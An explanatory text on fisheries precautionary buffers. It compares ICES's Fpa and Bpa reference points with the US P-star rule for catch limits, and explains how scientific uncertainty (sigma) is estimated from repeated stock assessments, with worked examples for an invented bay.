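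The new definition lowered Fpa for blue whiting from 0.53 to 0.32, the rate that passes the 5 per cent simulation, while Flim stayed at 0.88. The old Fpa was therefore about two-thirds higher than the new one. Its buffer for error in the fishing rate corresponds to a sigma of about 0.31. In 2016, when ICES used the old value, boats were fishing the stock above the maximum-yield rate of 0.32, but ICES still rated it as harvested sustainably on the precautionary test.

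The new definition made less difference to the advice. The maximum-yield rate for blue whiting was 0.32 in 2016 because ICES had already capped it at FP.05. Under the new definition, ICES called this cap Fpa and stopped calling a rate of 0.53 precautionary.

The 5 per cent risk means different things for Bpa and Fpa. For Bpa, it is the chance that a stock estimated to be exactly at Bpa is now below Blim, and it shrinks as the estimate rises. For Fpa, it is the share of years that the stock spends below Blim over the long run. If the years were independent, a 5 per cent risk each year would give a 64 per cent chance of at least one year below Blim in 20 years. In practice, bad years tend to come in groups, so the stock is less likely to fall below Blim at all, but if it does, it is likely to stay there for several years.

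### What the simulated risk assumes

ICES's advisory committee chose to calculate the new Fpa on the assumption that managers follow the ICES advice rule and cut fishing when the stock drops below its trigger. Albertsen and colleagues noted that a version without this assumption would be closer to the old meaning of Fpa, and recommended that version. If managers don't make the cuts, the real risk is higher than the 5 per cent ICES used to set the number.

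The assumption can also put Fpa above Flim, which looks absurd for a precautionary point. Albertsen and colleagues list this among the known problems with ICES's system. In the invented bay, fishing at a constant rate of 0.36, above the Flim of 0.32, would shrink the stock to 20,000 tonnes, half its limit of 40,000. But if managers reduce the rate in proportion once the stock falls below 80,000 tonnes, the stock settles at about 61,500 tonnes, where the actual rate is 0.28. If the stock doesn't fluctuate much, 0.36 could then pass the 5 per cent test. It would fit the definition of Fpa, but it is safe only when managers also apply the reductions, and a reader who saw the number alone could mistake it for a safe constant rate.

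Some evidence suggests that the cap works when it applies. In the simulation of 68 stocks in which ICES's rule was the least robust, its performance "improved notably" for stocks where FP.05 was low enough to hold the fishing rate down. Most of these stocks had a Blim above 10 per cent of unfished biomass. When Blim is very low, even heavy fishing may have a simulated risk under 5 per cent, in which case the cap does not reduce the fishing rate.

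When a stock's Bpa is set at Bloss and Blim is calculated back from it, a larger sigma gives a lower Blim, which lets a higher fishing rate pass the test. Unless scientists also increase the error in the simulation, a less certain assessment can raise the permitted fishing rate, although a precautionary buffer is meant to do the opposite.

ICES now revises its reference points often. Silvar-Viladomiu and colleagues reviewed 79 stocks with full assessments and found that scientists had updated most of the reference points in the previous five years, usually with the standard simulation software. For 11 stocks, the scientists had used a fuller simulation of the whole management system. But because of the switch to FP.05, the maximum-yield fishing rate for four stocks came from a recent test against an older Blim that scientists hadn't revisited.

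The review also addresses Hauge and colleagues' complaint, at least partly. Silvar-Viladomiu and colleagues found only "occasional inconsistencies" with ICES's guidelines, which suggests that by 2022 scientists mostly followed a common procedure. But the workshop that discussed the review reported that ICES lacked complete records of the settings behind its reference points, which makes it hard for an outsider to recalculate a buffer or test how much it depends on one of those settings.

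## The US P-star rule for setting catch below the overfishing limit

A US fishery council applies its buffer to the catch rather than to the stock. Its scientists calculate the largest catch the law would allow if their estimates were exactly right, then reduce it. P-star is the probability the council accepts that the reduced catch is still too large.

### From the overfishing limit to the catch target

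The US system has up to four catch figures for each stock, and none may be larger than the one above it.

| Figure | What it is | What the cut from the figure above allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Overfishing limit (OFL) | The catch from fishing the estimated stock at the maximum permitted rate | – |
| Acceptable biological catch (ABC) | The most that the council's scientists will recommend | Scientific uncertainty |
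| Annual catch limit | The most that boats may take in the year | Economic, social and ecological concerns, and sometimes imperfect control of the catch |
| Annual catch target (optional) | The catch that managers aim for | Imperfect control of the catch |

Suppose the bay is in US waters and scientists estimate its stock at 100,000 tonnes. At the maximum rate of 0.20, the OFL is 20,000 tonnes. With a sigma of 0.3 and a P-star of 0.40, the ABC is 18,500 tonnes, and the council adopts that as its annual catch limit. If boats usually land 5 per cent more than managers intend, the council can aim for 17,600 tonnes to keep the actual catch near the limit.

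The cut from 20,000 to 18,500 tonnes allows for scientists' uncertainty about how large the stock is and how hard boats can fish it. Managers also can't fully control or count the catch, which is the reason for the further cut to 17,600 tonnes. Reports arrive late, some landings go unreported, and some discarded fish die. Sport fishing is especially hard to track because officials estimate its catch from surveys. Managers can judge the size of this problem by comparing past catches with past targets.

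Congress created the annual catch limit in 2006, when it amended the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main US fisheries law. Councils must set limits "at a level such that overfishing does not occur" and no higher than their scientists recommend. The Act doesn't define most of these terms, but the National Marine Fisheries Service (NOAA Fisheries) does in *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Annual Catch Limits; National Standard Guidelines* (2009). Under the Act, these guidelines are only advisory.

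The Service made the catch target compulsory in its draft but optional after public comment. Some commenters wanted the guidelines to require a buffer between the OFL and the ABC. The Service refused because it thought a buffer might sometimes be unnecessary, but it added that if a council sets the OFL, the ABC and the annual catch limit at the same figure without a good justification, the Secretary of Commerce may presume that the plan won't prevent overfishing. If the catch exceeds its limit more than once in four years, the council should re-evaluate its system.

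A 2016 revision changed the guidance on control rules for acceptable biological catch (ABC) and on judging overfishing over several years (Federal Register, 2016). The National Marine Fisheries Service (2016) said the aim was partly to let councils phase in changes to the ABC. The basic structure stayed the same, and the text circulated by the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2017) still includes the ABC and the annual catch limit among its reference points.

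### The formula

The ABC formula works much like ICES's formula for Bpa. If errors in the OFL are lognormal, then

ABC = OFL × exp(sigma × z)

where z is the point on a normal curve that has a share P-star of the area to its left. For a P-star of 0.40, z is −0.253. With a sigma of 0.36, the exponent is −0.091, and the ABC is 91 per cent of the OFL. When P-star is 0.5, z is zero and there is no buffer, however poor the assessment.

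| P-star | ABC as a share of OFL, sigma 0.36 | Sigma 0.72 | Sigma 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 96% | 91% | 83% |
| 0.40 | 91% | 83% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 62% | 38% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 31% | 9% |

The three sigmas are the Pacific council's original defaults for stocks with good, moderate and poor data. Ralston, Punt and colleagues derived the 0.36 for stocks with good data in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (2011) by comparing repeated assessments of 17 west-coast stocks. The council's scientists doubled it for stocks with moderate data and quadrupled it for stocks with poor data.

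When P-star is close to 0.5, the buffer responds only weakly to uncertainty. A fourfold increase in sigma lowers the ABC from 96 to 83 per cent of the OFL at a P-star of 0.45, and from 78 to 38 per cent at 0.25. An uncertainty-based buffer is meant to reward better data with a higher ABC, and a council that chooses a high P-star gives up much of that reward.

P-star also does not reflect how far the catch exceeds the true OFL. At a P-star of 0.40, a stock with a sigma of 0.36 has about a 1.5 per cent chance that its ABC is more than double the true OFL. For a stock with a sigma of 1.44, the chance is 23 per cent, even though the buffer is larger. The Fisheries Leadership & Sustainability Forum's *Risk Policy and Managing for Uncertainty Across the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2012), a survey based on interviews in all eight council regions, similarly observed that the approach addresses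 the probability of overfishing more than its consequences.

The method grew out of Caddy and McGarvey's formula for a target fishing rate, which treated the limit as known exactly. Prager and colleagues (2003) allowed for error in the limit as well, and suggested a correction for fisheries that regularly miss their targets. Shertzer and colleagues (2008) replaced the formula with a simulation that could set catches for several years. Scientists simulate many copies of the stock, each with a slightly different size and productivity, and apply the same catch to all of them. They adjust the catch until the share of copies in which fishing exceeds the maximum rate equals P-star, then move every copy forward a year and repeat the search. Prager and Shertzer (2010) returned to the simpler problem of deriving a single year's ABC from the OFL.

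### Why P-star stops at 0.5

A P-star above 0.5 would put the ABC above the OFL, which the guidelines forbid. The D.C. Circuit had already rejected a catch limit that was more likely than not to allow overfishing in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Daley* (2000), before the guidelines existed.

The case was about summer flounder, a depleted stock on the Atlantic coast. For 1999, the management plan set a target fishing rate of 0.24, which was also the overfishing threshold. Three quotas were under discussion.

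| Who proposed it | Quota, million pounds | Chance of meeting the target | Equivalent P-star |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitoring committee | 14.645 | 50% | 0.50 |
| The Service | 18.52 | at most 18% | at least 0.82 |
| The Mid-Atlantic council | 20.20 | 3% | 0.97 |

The Service called the council's figure "unacceptably risk-prone" and adopted its own. It had planned to restrict how boats divided their catch, which might have improved the odds, but decided it lacked the authority to impose this on the states and made the restriction voluntary. One of its advisers recommended switching to the committee's quota, but the Service declined.

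The judges found the quota "unreasonable, plain and simple". The Service's lawyer had conceded that the law required a "fairly high level of confidence" that fishing would stay within the target rate, and the court held that this meant a chance of at least 50 per cent. It noted that the Service had used the same standard in its plan for Atlantic tunas, swordfish and sharks. The court also held that conservation takes priority under the Act, so managers may weigh economic harm only when choosing between plans that conserve fish about equally well.

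The ruling set a minimum of 50 per cent, which is low for "fairly high" confidence. That phrase came from an earlier appeal, summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Fishermen's Dock Coop., Inc. v. Brown*. Fishers had objected to a quota with an 81 per cent chance of meeting its target. Another estimate would have given a larger quota with a 59 per cent chance, but the court upheld the more cautious one. Together, the two rulings let managers choose a chance of success well above 50 per cent but not below it.

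According to the Forum, the guidelines have the same 50 per cent ceiling. The National Academies' *Science and Its Role in the National Marine Fisheries Service* (2002) used the flounder case to illustrate how the council system puts the Service in a difficult position when it applies scientific advice. The 2006 amendment made the scientists' recommendation binding on the council, so a council could no longer propose a quota far above the scientific advice and leave the Service to reject it.

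### Who chooses what

Under the guidelines, scientists estimate the uncertainty, and the council decides how much risk of overfishing to accept. The council's members include state officials and people appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The council tells its scientific committee which P-star to use, and the committee combines it with sigma to recommend an ABC.

Some commenters on the 2008 draft argued that allowing for uncertainty was entirely a matter of policy, so scientists should supply the OFL and councils should decide how far below it to set the catch. The Service disagreed, because how uncertain an estimate is doesn't depend on anyone's tolerance for risk. Having scientists assess the uncertainty also makes it harder for a council to get a larger catch by overstating how certain the science is.

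The two jobs are harder to separate in practice. Scientists may recommend an ABC that differs from the formula's result if they explain why. They also have to choose which errors sigma includes, and that choice can't be purely technical when some errors are impossible to measure. According to a paper by the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's scientific committee (2015), if the assumed spread of the OFL is wrong, P-star is no longer the probability of overfishing, only an ad hoc way of producing a buffer. A council that chooses a P-star of 0.40 may then be accepting an actual probability of 0.45 or 0.30.

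### How councils chose their values

Ralston and colleagues found few precedents for choosing a P-star, because few fishery bodies had cut catches in proportion to uncertainty. They took their two examples from marine mammals. The International Whaling Commission's procedure for baleen whales sets the catch limit close to the 40th percentile of the calculated range. The US rule for accidental deaths of marine mammals uses the 20th percentile of estimated abundance.

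The Pacific council set a maximum P-star of 0.45 for its best-assessed groundfish and can choose lower values for individual stocks. In June 2012 it chose 0.40 for sablefish, to make the stock more likely to grow in the short term. It chose 0.30 for spiny dogfish, a small shark, because the standard substitute for the species' maximum fishing rate didn't suit its biology. The dogfish decision used P-star to cover doubt about the limit itself, which Ralston and colleagues' sigma leaves out because it assumes that scientists know the maximum rate almost exactly.

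According to the Forum, the council had previously cut the OFL by a flat 25, 50 or 75 per cent, depending on data quality. The formula gives the cuts a clearer rationale, but with a P-star of 0.45 and the original sigmas, it reduces the OFL by only 4, 9 or 17 per cent.

**The Mid-Atlantic council** made P-star, the chance of overfishing it would accept, depend on the size of the stock. Under the policy it adopted in 2011, P-star was 0.40 for a typical species at or above the size that gives maximum sustainable yield. The maximum was 0.35 for species with unusual biology that the assessment didn't fully cover. Below the maximum-yield size, P-star fell as the stock shrank. At a tenth of that size, P-star reached zero, and so did the ABC.

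The sliding scale makes the permitted catch fall much faster than the stock. When the council's scientists don't trust an assessment's own error estimate, they assume by default a coefficient of variation of 100 per cent, which is a sigma of about 0.83. With that error, a typical stock at its maximum-yield size has an ABC of 81 per cent of the OFL. If the stock halves, the OFL also halves, P-star falls to about 0.18, and the ABC falls to 46 per cent of the new OFL, so the permitted catch drops by about 70 per cent.

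A National Marine Fisheries Service rule (2018) added a way of setting catches that was meant to make quotas more stable. In 2020, the council made its risk policy more permissive. It raised the maximum P-star to 0.45 for a stock at its maximum-yield size and to 0.49 for one at least 1.5 times that size, and it dropped the separate scale for unusual species. With the same default error, a stock at its maximum-yield size would now have an ABC of 90 per cent of the OFL instead of 81 per cent.

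**The Gulf of Mexico council** used a scoring table, which appears in the South Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Acceptable Biological Catch control rule* (2011). Scientists give an assessment penalty points for weaknesses, such as relying on substitute reference points or failing to check whether past estimates were consistently wrong. With the example's maximum of four points, the formula amounts to

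P-star = 0.45 × 3^(−points ÷ 4)

P-star ranges from 0.45 for an assessment with no penalty points to 0.15 for one with all four. The worked example has 1.33 points for assessment type and 1.50 for how it handled uncertainty, so its P-star is 0.21. The Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) still describes a similar risk table for the Gulf's best-assessed stocks.

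The Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council's *ABC Control Rule* (2011) is less convincing for stocks with no assessment. If scientists judge that recent catches are probably safe, it sets the OFL at the average catch plus two standard deviations. The default ABC is the average plus one standard deviation, with a stated 16 per cent risk of exceeding the OFL. That figure reflects how much catches vary from year to year, not how many fish there are. With the same average catch, a more erratic fishery therefore gets a larger catch limit. If catches average 1,000 tonnes with a standard deviation of 200, the ABC is 1,200 tonnes. If the standard deviation is 400, the buffer doubles, but the ABC rises to 1,400 tonnes.

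The South Atlantic Fishery Management Council started from a P-star of 50 per cent and subtracted points based on the information in the assessment, how well it described its uncertainty, the state of the stock, and how vulnerable the species was to overfishing. The council's *Using the probabilistic MCB runs to set management parameters* reports that P-star for black sea bass rose from 37.5 to 40 per cent when scientists began running the assessment many times with varied inputs, which gave a fuller picture of its errors.

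There is a practical reason for a council to raise P-star, the risk it accepts, when the science improves. An assessment that leaves out some sources of error has too small a sigma, and a lower P-star compensates. Once scientists include those errors, sigma grows and the lower P-star is no longer needed. But adjusting P-star for the quality of the science seems to mix up the council's job with the scientists', and P-star then no longer clearly shows how much risk the council accepts.

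The black sea bass update also produced an ABC above the maximum sustainable yield, which the council had traditionally used as the OFL. This isn't necessarily an error, because good recruitment can support a large catch for a few years. But the ABC also implied a fishing rate above the official maximum. The mismatch arose because scientists had calculated the catch from many varied model runs and the maximum rate from a single run. A P-star below 0.5 guarantees a buffer only when the catch and the limit come from the same analysis.

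### Is a 40 per cent risk precautionary?

A 40 or 45 per cent chance of overfishing seems strange for a precautionary rule, and it clearly fails the UN Fish Stocks Agreement's test of a "very low" risk. In 2008, some commenters on the draft guidelines asked for compulsory buffers that gave a high probability of avoiding overfishing, but the final version doesn't require them.

P-star is the chance that one year's catch is above the true OFL, which can happen while the stock is large and healthy. The 5 per cent used by ICES is the chance that the stock is below Blim, so comparing the two figures does not show that ICES is eight times as cautious.

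The invented bay shows how different these events are. Its stock would shrink to its biomass limit only if boats kept fishing at a rate of 0.32, 60 per cent above the US maximum of 0.20. With a P-star of 0.40 and a sigma of 0.36, the chance that a year's ABC implies a rate that high is about 6 per cent, and the rate would have to last for years to bring the stock down to the limit. So for a well-assessed stock, 40 per cent on the US measure could be compatible with something close to ICES's 5 per cent. This isn't true of a poorly assessed stock, because with a sigma of 1.44 the chance of a rate above 0.32 is 28 per cent.

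Measured by P-star, ICES is less cautious than the US. If ICES's estimate of the maximum-yield rate is as likely to be too high as too low, advice to fish at that rate has a P-star of about 0.50, unless the 5 per cent test lowers it.

The main defence of a high P-star is that a single year of overfishing is reversible. Ralston and colleagues note that overfishing is judged year by year, and that a stock becomes depleted through chronic overfishing. Suppose boats in the bay take 26,000 tonnes from a stock of 100,000 when the true OFL is 20,000. The stock falls to 94,000 tonnes, still more than twice its limit. If managers discover the mistake and allow about 14,000 tonnes the next year, the stock returns to 100,000 tonnes.

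This defence works only if managers discover the mistake. If there is no new assessment and boats take 26,000 tonnes every year, the bay's stock is close to its precautionary point after five years and below its limit after eight. Many US stocks go years without a new assessment, and a new one may repeat the old one's error. The Service acknowledged in 2009 that many assessments had repeatedly overestimated how large a stock would be in the near future. With a P-star of 0.40, those stocks may be overfished for many years in a row, rather than in four years out of ten at random, and a mistake that could have been reversed early can deplete them.

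## How scientific uncertainty is measured

The ICES and US buffers both depend on sigma, the size of the error in an estimate. Scientists can't measure that error directly, because they would need to know the true number of fish. They can instead use the margin of error that an assessment model produces with its estimate, or check how much the estimate changes when they assess the same stock again. On the US west coast, the second method gives an error about twice as large as the first.

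### The error inside one assessment

An assessment model contains many unknown quantities, called parameters, such as the rate at which fish die naturally. Software searches for the values that best fit the data, then checks how quickly the fit worsens as those values change. If it worsens quickly, the data allow only a narrow range of stock sizes, so the margin of error is small.

Ralston and colleagues collected these margins from the latest assessments of 17 well-studied west-coast stocks. For the stock's size in the final year, the coefficient of variation averaged 18 per cent and ranged from 9 to 41 per cent. They thought the average was certainly too low, because scientists had fixed important parameters in advance in nearly all the assessments. The software treats a fixed parameter as known exactly, so the margin of error leaves out any doubt about it.

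Scientists fix more parameters when they have less data, so a worse assessment can appear more certain. In the invented bay, suppose the survey leaves an error of 0.15 in the stock estimate, and uncertainty about the natural death rate adds an independent error of 0.25. A model that estimates both the stock and the death rate gives a sigma of 0.29. Managers then cut the survey budget, and the survey's error rises to 0.20. The data are no longer good enough to estimate the death rate, so scientists fix it at a plausible value. The model now gives a sigma of 0.20, although the real error has grown to at least 0.32. If managers took sigma straight from the model, they would allow a larger catch after the survey got worse.

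### Comparing assessments of the same stock

Pacific whiting is one of the best-studied and most valuable fish on the west coast, and scientists assessed it 15 times in 18 years. The 15 estimates of its 1985 spawning biomass ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. They differed because of changes in the structure of the models, the fixed parameters, the available data, the software, and the people who did and reviewed the assessments.

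Ralston and colleagues used this kind of disagreement as their measure of error. They gathered 81 full assessments of the 17 stocks, from two for a rockfish called chilipepper to 15 for whiting. They excluded updates in which scientists had only added new data, since the council's rules restrict how much an update can change. For each stock, they looked at up to 20 recent years. They took the logarithm of every biomass estimate for a given year, averaged the logarithms, and recorded how far each one was from that average. Sigma is then

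sigma = √(sum of squared deviations ÷ sum of (n − 1))

where n is the number of assessments that cover a given year, and both sums run over all the years. If three assessments of the bay put the stock in one year at 80,000, 100,000 and 125,000 tonnes, the deviations are −0.223, 0 and 0.223. Their squares add up to 0.10, which divided by 2 gives 0.05, so sigma is 0.22.

Pooling nearly 1,000 deviations from the 17 stocks gave a sigma of 0.358, which the council rounded to 0.36. This corresponds to a coefficient of variation, √(exp(sigma²) − 1), of 37 per cent, compared with an average of 18 per cent from single assessments. If the two kinds of error were independent, their combined sigma would be about 0.40, but they probably overlap.

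The gap was widest for shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish. Its latest assessment had a margin of error of only 9 per cent, the joint lowest of all, but its three assessments disagreed so much that its sigma was 0.92. The main reason was new evidence that fishing gear catches fewer of the largest fish, so large fish could be missing from the catch but still present in the sea. An earlier model assumed that the gear didn't miss large fish, so its margin of error couldn't include this possibility.

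The pooled figure doesn't depend much on the method. Ralston and colleagues tried two other ways of measuring the disagreement, and the average across stocks stayed between 0.31 and 0.38. Using only the last 5, 10 or 15 years also made little difference. Their 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.342 to 0.374 was calculated as if all the deviations were independent, but each assessment supplied about a dozen of them, and successive assessments of a stock share most of their data. Counting each assessment as one observation would widen the interval to roughly 0.31 to 0.43.

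Sigma for an individual stock is much less reliable than the pooled value. Darkblotched rockfish had the lowest sigma, 0.10, but it was based on only three assessments. In *Leveraging what we do not know to quantify uncertainty in fisheries management*, Privitera-Johnson (2019) repeated the analysis with newer assessments. Darkblotched rockfish had six by then, and its sigma had risen to 0.27. Sigma had also risen for nine of the other 12 stocks with new assessments, and the pooled value had reached 0.40. The close agreement among the first few assessments of some stocks was probably luck.

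### Why 0.36 is a lower bound

An overfishing limit (OFL) depends on an estimate of the current stock, a forecast and a maximum fishing rate, but the value of 0.36 covers only error in the stock estimate. Ralston and colleagues left out forecast error and error in the maximum rate, and they called the second omission "an obvious simplification". They also expected the effects of climate and interactions between species on the limit to be hard to quantify. For these reasons, they described 0.36 as a lower bound on total uncertainty.

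Ralston and colleagues' method can't detect a mistake that every assessment shares, including errors that all run in one direction. The comparison of past and later estimates that ICES's 2008 group described has the same limitation. Ralston and colleagues made a preliminary check against expert judgement, using the low, middle and high versions of the stock that west-coast assessments must include, with the middle one twice as likely as either of the others. The spread was wider than the pooled figure of 37 per cent in three of nine cases. This gives no sign that the pooled figure is far too low, although the same experts may have overlooked the same errors.

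### A check on the ICES buffer

Even this lower bound is well above the sigma of about 0.2 behind the usual ICES buffer, which puts Bpa at 1.39 times Blim. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the two is

ln(1.39) = 0.329

If the true sigma is 0.36, that gap is only 0.329 ÷ 0.36 = 0.91 standard deviations wide, not 1.645. Assuming normally distributed errors, a stock estimated to be exactly at Bpa would then have about an 18 per cent chance of being below Blim. Bpa would have to be 1.81 times Blim to bring the risk back to 5 per cent.

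A sigma of 0.2 is close to the average margin of error that Ralston and colleagues found within single assessments. It may be about right for one model's precision, but it leaves little room for the next model to produce a different estimate.

The 18 per cent is not an estimate of ICES's actual risk. Ralston and colleagues warned that their figure might not apply elsewhere, because regions differ in their data and in how scientists assess stocks. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* describes a wider study in which the amount of variation also differed by region. When ICES adopts a new model, it may recalculate Blim as well as the stock estimate. If both rise by a fifth, the stock is no closer to its limit than before.

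The US formula is less sensitive to a wrong sigma. If a council accepts a 40 per cent chance of overfishing (a P-star of 0.40) and assumes a sigma of 0.36, but the true sigma is twice as large, the real chance rises only to 45 per cent.

### Stocks with poorer data

The Pacific council's groundfish plan covers about 90 species, and scientists had assessed fewer than 30 per cent of them by 2011. Most of the rest had no repeated assessments to compare. The larger sigmas for stocks with moderate and poor data, 0.72 and 1.44, are therefore judgements rather than measurements. The council's scientists agreed that a stock with less data can't have less uncertainty, and the sigmas are based on that agreement. A sigma of 0.72 means that the true value has a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of about two of the estimate. For 1.44, the factor is about four. The analysis doesn't show that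 these factors are right, but the multipliers do prevent the problem in the bay example, where a poorer survey led to a smaller sigma and a larger catch.

The choice of data category can affect the catch more than refining sigma does. In 2011, the Pacific Fishery Management Council classed English sole as a stock with good data and set its acceptable biological catch (ABC) 4 per cent below the OFL. The draft default limits for 2027 in the council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) put the ABC 22.2 per cent below the OFL, which matches the current reduction for a stock with poor data.

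Other councils also sort stocks by the quality of their data. According to the Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council, New England's was the only council without such tiers as of 2019, though the Caribbean council was still developing its rules. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *OFL CV Guidance Document* says total uncertainty is too difficult to quantify accurately, so the scientific committee assigns a value even for stocks with full assessments.

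### Measuring the overfishing limit itself

A council applies its buffer to the OFL, but Ralston and colleagues had measured disagreement about biomass. Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019), in *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management for estimating among-assessment variation*, measured disagreement about the OFL directly. They used 18 recent assessments of seven west-coast groundfish stocks. For each year from 1994 to 2008, they projected each assessment's estimate of the stock forward one year and calculated the resulting OFL. They then compared the OFLs from different assessments of the same stock.

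Two assessments can give similar estimates of how many fish there are but different estimates of the overfishing limit (OFL), which is how much boats can safely catch. This is because the OFL also depends on how fast the fish grow and die, and on which sizes the gear catches. In a set of 25-year projections, lingcod had a sigma of 0.21 for spawning biomass and 0.72 for the OFL, while Pacific ocean perch had a sigma of 0.85 for biomass and 0.38 for the OFL.

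Across the seven stocks, sigma for the one-year overfishing limit (OFL) was 0.562 when recruitment followed a fixed formula and 0.452 when it varied at random. The older biomass method gave 0.286 for the same 18 assessments, so the choice of stocks doesn't explain the higher figures.

Random recruitment made sigma smaller, although an extra source of variation should make it larger. The likely cause is how the method counts observations. Canary rockfish had two assessments, so the fixed version divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, which is 1. The random version runs 100 projections from each assessment and treats all 200 as separate observations, which is roughly the same as dividing by 2. This change alone would reduce sigma by a factor of 1.41, close to the actual reduction from 1.185 to 0.820, a factor of 1.45.

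The council's scientists chose the method with random recruitment. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019), its result at that stage was 0.439. The seven stocks had varied less than the full set under the older method, so the committee scaled the figure up:

0.439 × (0.389 ÷ 0.342) = 0.50

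The published paper gives 0.521 with slightly revised inputs and reports that the committee rounded it to 0.50. Applying the same scaling to the 0.562 from fixed recruitment would have given a sigma of about 0.64.

Privitera-Johnson and Punt thought that even their estimates were probably too low. They assumed in their projections that growth, natural deaths and stock productivity stay constant, but there is evidence that these have changed for several stocks.

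### Older assessments

The committee also made sigma grow as an assessment ages. This was based on simulations in which a stock starts out smaller than scientists think, but boats take the full catch that the official estimate allows. That catch is a larger share of the smaller stock, so the gap between the real and the estimated stock widens each year. Across the stocks tested, the error grew by about 7.5 per cent of its starting value a year, which gives

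sigma = baseline × (1 + 0.075 × (years since assessment − 1))

Some fisheries take much less than their limit, so the committee checked whether assuming a full catch had exaggerated the growth. Leaving out two such stocks made very little difference.

The clock restarts when scientists complete a full assessment or update the data in an existing one, but not when they only add recent catches. Sigma doesn't grow for stocks with poor data, because their OFL is constant rather than projected. The baselines for moderate and poor data are still two and four times the baseline for good data, so they rose to 1.0 and 2.0 without any new evidence about those stocks.

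With a P-star of 0.45, the changes had these effects.

| Quality of data | Original sigma, and cut from OFL to ABC | Current values in year 1 | Current values in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.36, 4.4% | 0.50, 6.1% | 0.84, 10.0% |
| Moderate | 0.72, 8.7% | 1.00, 11.8% | 1.68, 19.0% |
| Poor | 1.44, 16.6% | 2.00, 22.2% | 2.00, 22.2% |

The draft limits for 2027 and 2028 follow the same pattern. The cut for sablefish is 6.5 per cent in 2027 and 7.0 per cent in 2028, which matches the formula for a recent assessment with good data. The cut for arrowtooth flounder was 17 per cent in 2011, and is 34.6 per cent in the draft for 2027 and 35.8 per cent for 2028. The two draft figures match the formula for a stock with moderate data, a P-star of 0.40 and an assessment that is ten years old in 2027 and eleven in 2028.

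A growing sigma gives fishers a reason to support regular assessments, but it has also drawn complaints about lower catches. The National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (2025) lists several stocks whose catch limits fell between 2020 and 2025, including canary rockfish by 58 per cent and shortspine thornyhead by 68 per cent. It attributes the falls partly to new assessments and partly to the growing sigma. But sigma explains very little of the fall in the canary rockfish limit. The cut from OFL to ABC was 6.5 per cent in 2025 and would have been 4.4 per cent under the old rule, a difference that lowers the catch limit by about 2 per cent. New estimates of the stock probably account for most of the rest.

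In that report, staff found no other council with a formal rule for increasing sigma as assessments age. The Pacific council's rule appears only in its instructions for stock assessments, not in its management plan. One option in the report is to raise the maximum P-star from 0.45 to 0.499, which would require the council's scientists to confirm that sigma didn't need to change in response. The maximum was still 0.45 in the 2026 analysis. With a P-star of 0.499, even a sigma of 2.0 would reduce the catch by only half a per cent.

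## Triggers, and how whole rules are tested in simulation

A precautionary buffer protects a stock only if managers reduce fishing as the stock nears its limit. Control rules set in advance when the cuts begin and how large they are. Whether the cuts are enough depends on assessment errors, delays and runs of poor recruitment. These can occur together, so scientists test whole rules on simulated stocks.

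### The ICES advice rule

As of 2022, ICES set its advice in three steps for a long-lived stock that had a full assessment but no management plan acceptable to ICES.

1. If the stock is at or above its trigger, ICES advises fishing at the full rate, which is the maximum-yield rate.
2. If the stock is below its trigger, ICES multiplies the full rate by the stock's size divided by the trigger.
3. If fishing at the reduced rate would leave the stock below Blim at the end of the year, ICES advises a smaller catch that brings it back to Blim. If no catch is small enough, or the forecast depends too heavily on assumptions, ICES advises zero catch until the stock is above Blim with high probability.

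The invented bay's control rule already works like steps 1 and 2. Suppose its managers replace their ban on fishing below the 40,000-tonne limit with step 3. If the stock shrinks by a quarter, from the 80,000-tonne trigger to 60,000 tonnes, the catch falls by 44 per cent, from 12,800 tonnes to 7,200, because boats take a smaller share of fewer fish.

At 31,000 tonnes, step 2 would allow a catch of 1,900 tonnes. Without fishing, the stock would grow by about 10,500 tonnes in a year, so this catch would leave it just short of 40,000 tonnes. ICES would instead advise a catch of about 1,500 tonnes, which would let the stock reach 40,000. At 29,000 tonnes, the stock would reach only 38,900 even without fishing, so ICES would advise no catch.

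*The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary* (Winker, Cardinale and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version of the last step, which allows no fishing whenever the stock is below Blim in the year the advice covers. That version would close the bay's fishery at 31,000 tonnes too. PelAC reports that ICES has changed its advice for such stocks, which may explain the difference.

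ICES has advised zero catch in practice. FishSec's *Overview* (2025) reports that ICES advised no catch of western Baltic cod for 2026 and 2027, after advising only 24 tonnes of accidental catch the year before. ICES (2025) also advised zero catch in the Celtic Seas after three consecutive years of little or no recruitment.

In principle, the trigger is the size that a stock fished at the maximum-yield rate falls below only 5 per cent of the time. Winker, Cardinale and colleagues point out in *Consistency and Robustness testing of candidate reference point systems* that more uncertainty lowers the trigger, so managers respond later. In the bay, where the stock settles at around 120,000 tonnes, the trigger would be about 86,000 tonnes if the standard deviation of the stock's size were 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, but 62,000 if it were 0.4. In practice, ICES usually uses Bpa as the trigger,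 so managers also respond late when a stock's limit is low.

### A US ramp and the duty to rebuild

Scientists call a gradual cut like the one in step 2 a ramp. The Mid-Atlantic council's sliding scale for P-star, the accepted chance of overfishing, is also a ramp. The table applies the council's 2011 scale and the ICES steps to the bay's stock, which has a maximum-yield size of 100,000 tonnes. It uses the council's default sigma of 0.83.

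| Estimated stock | Catch under the ICES steps | Catch under the Mid-Atlantic ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 t | 16,000 t | 16,200 t |
| 80,000 t | 12,800 t | 10,600 t |
| 60,000 t | 7,200 t | 6,300 t |
| 31,000 t | 1,500 t | 2,100 t |
| 29,000 t | 0 t | 1,800 t |

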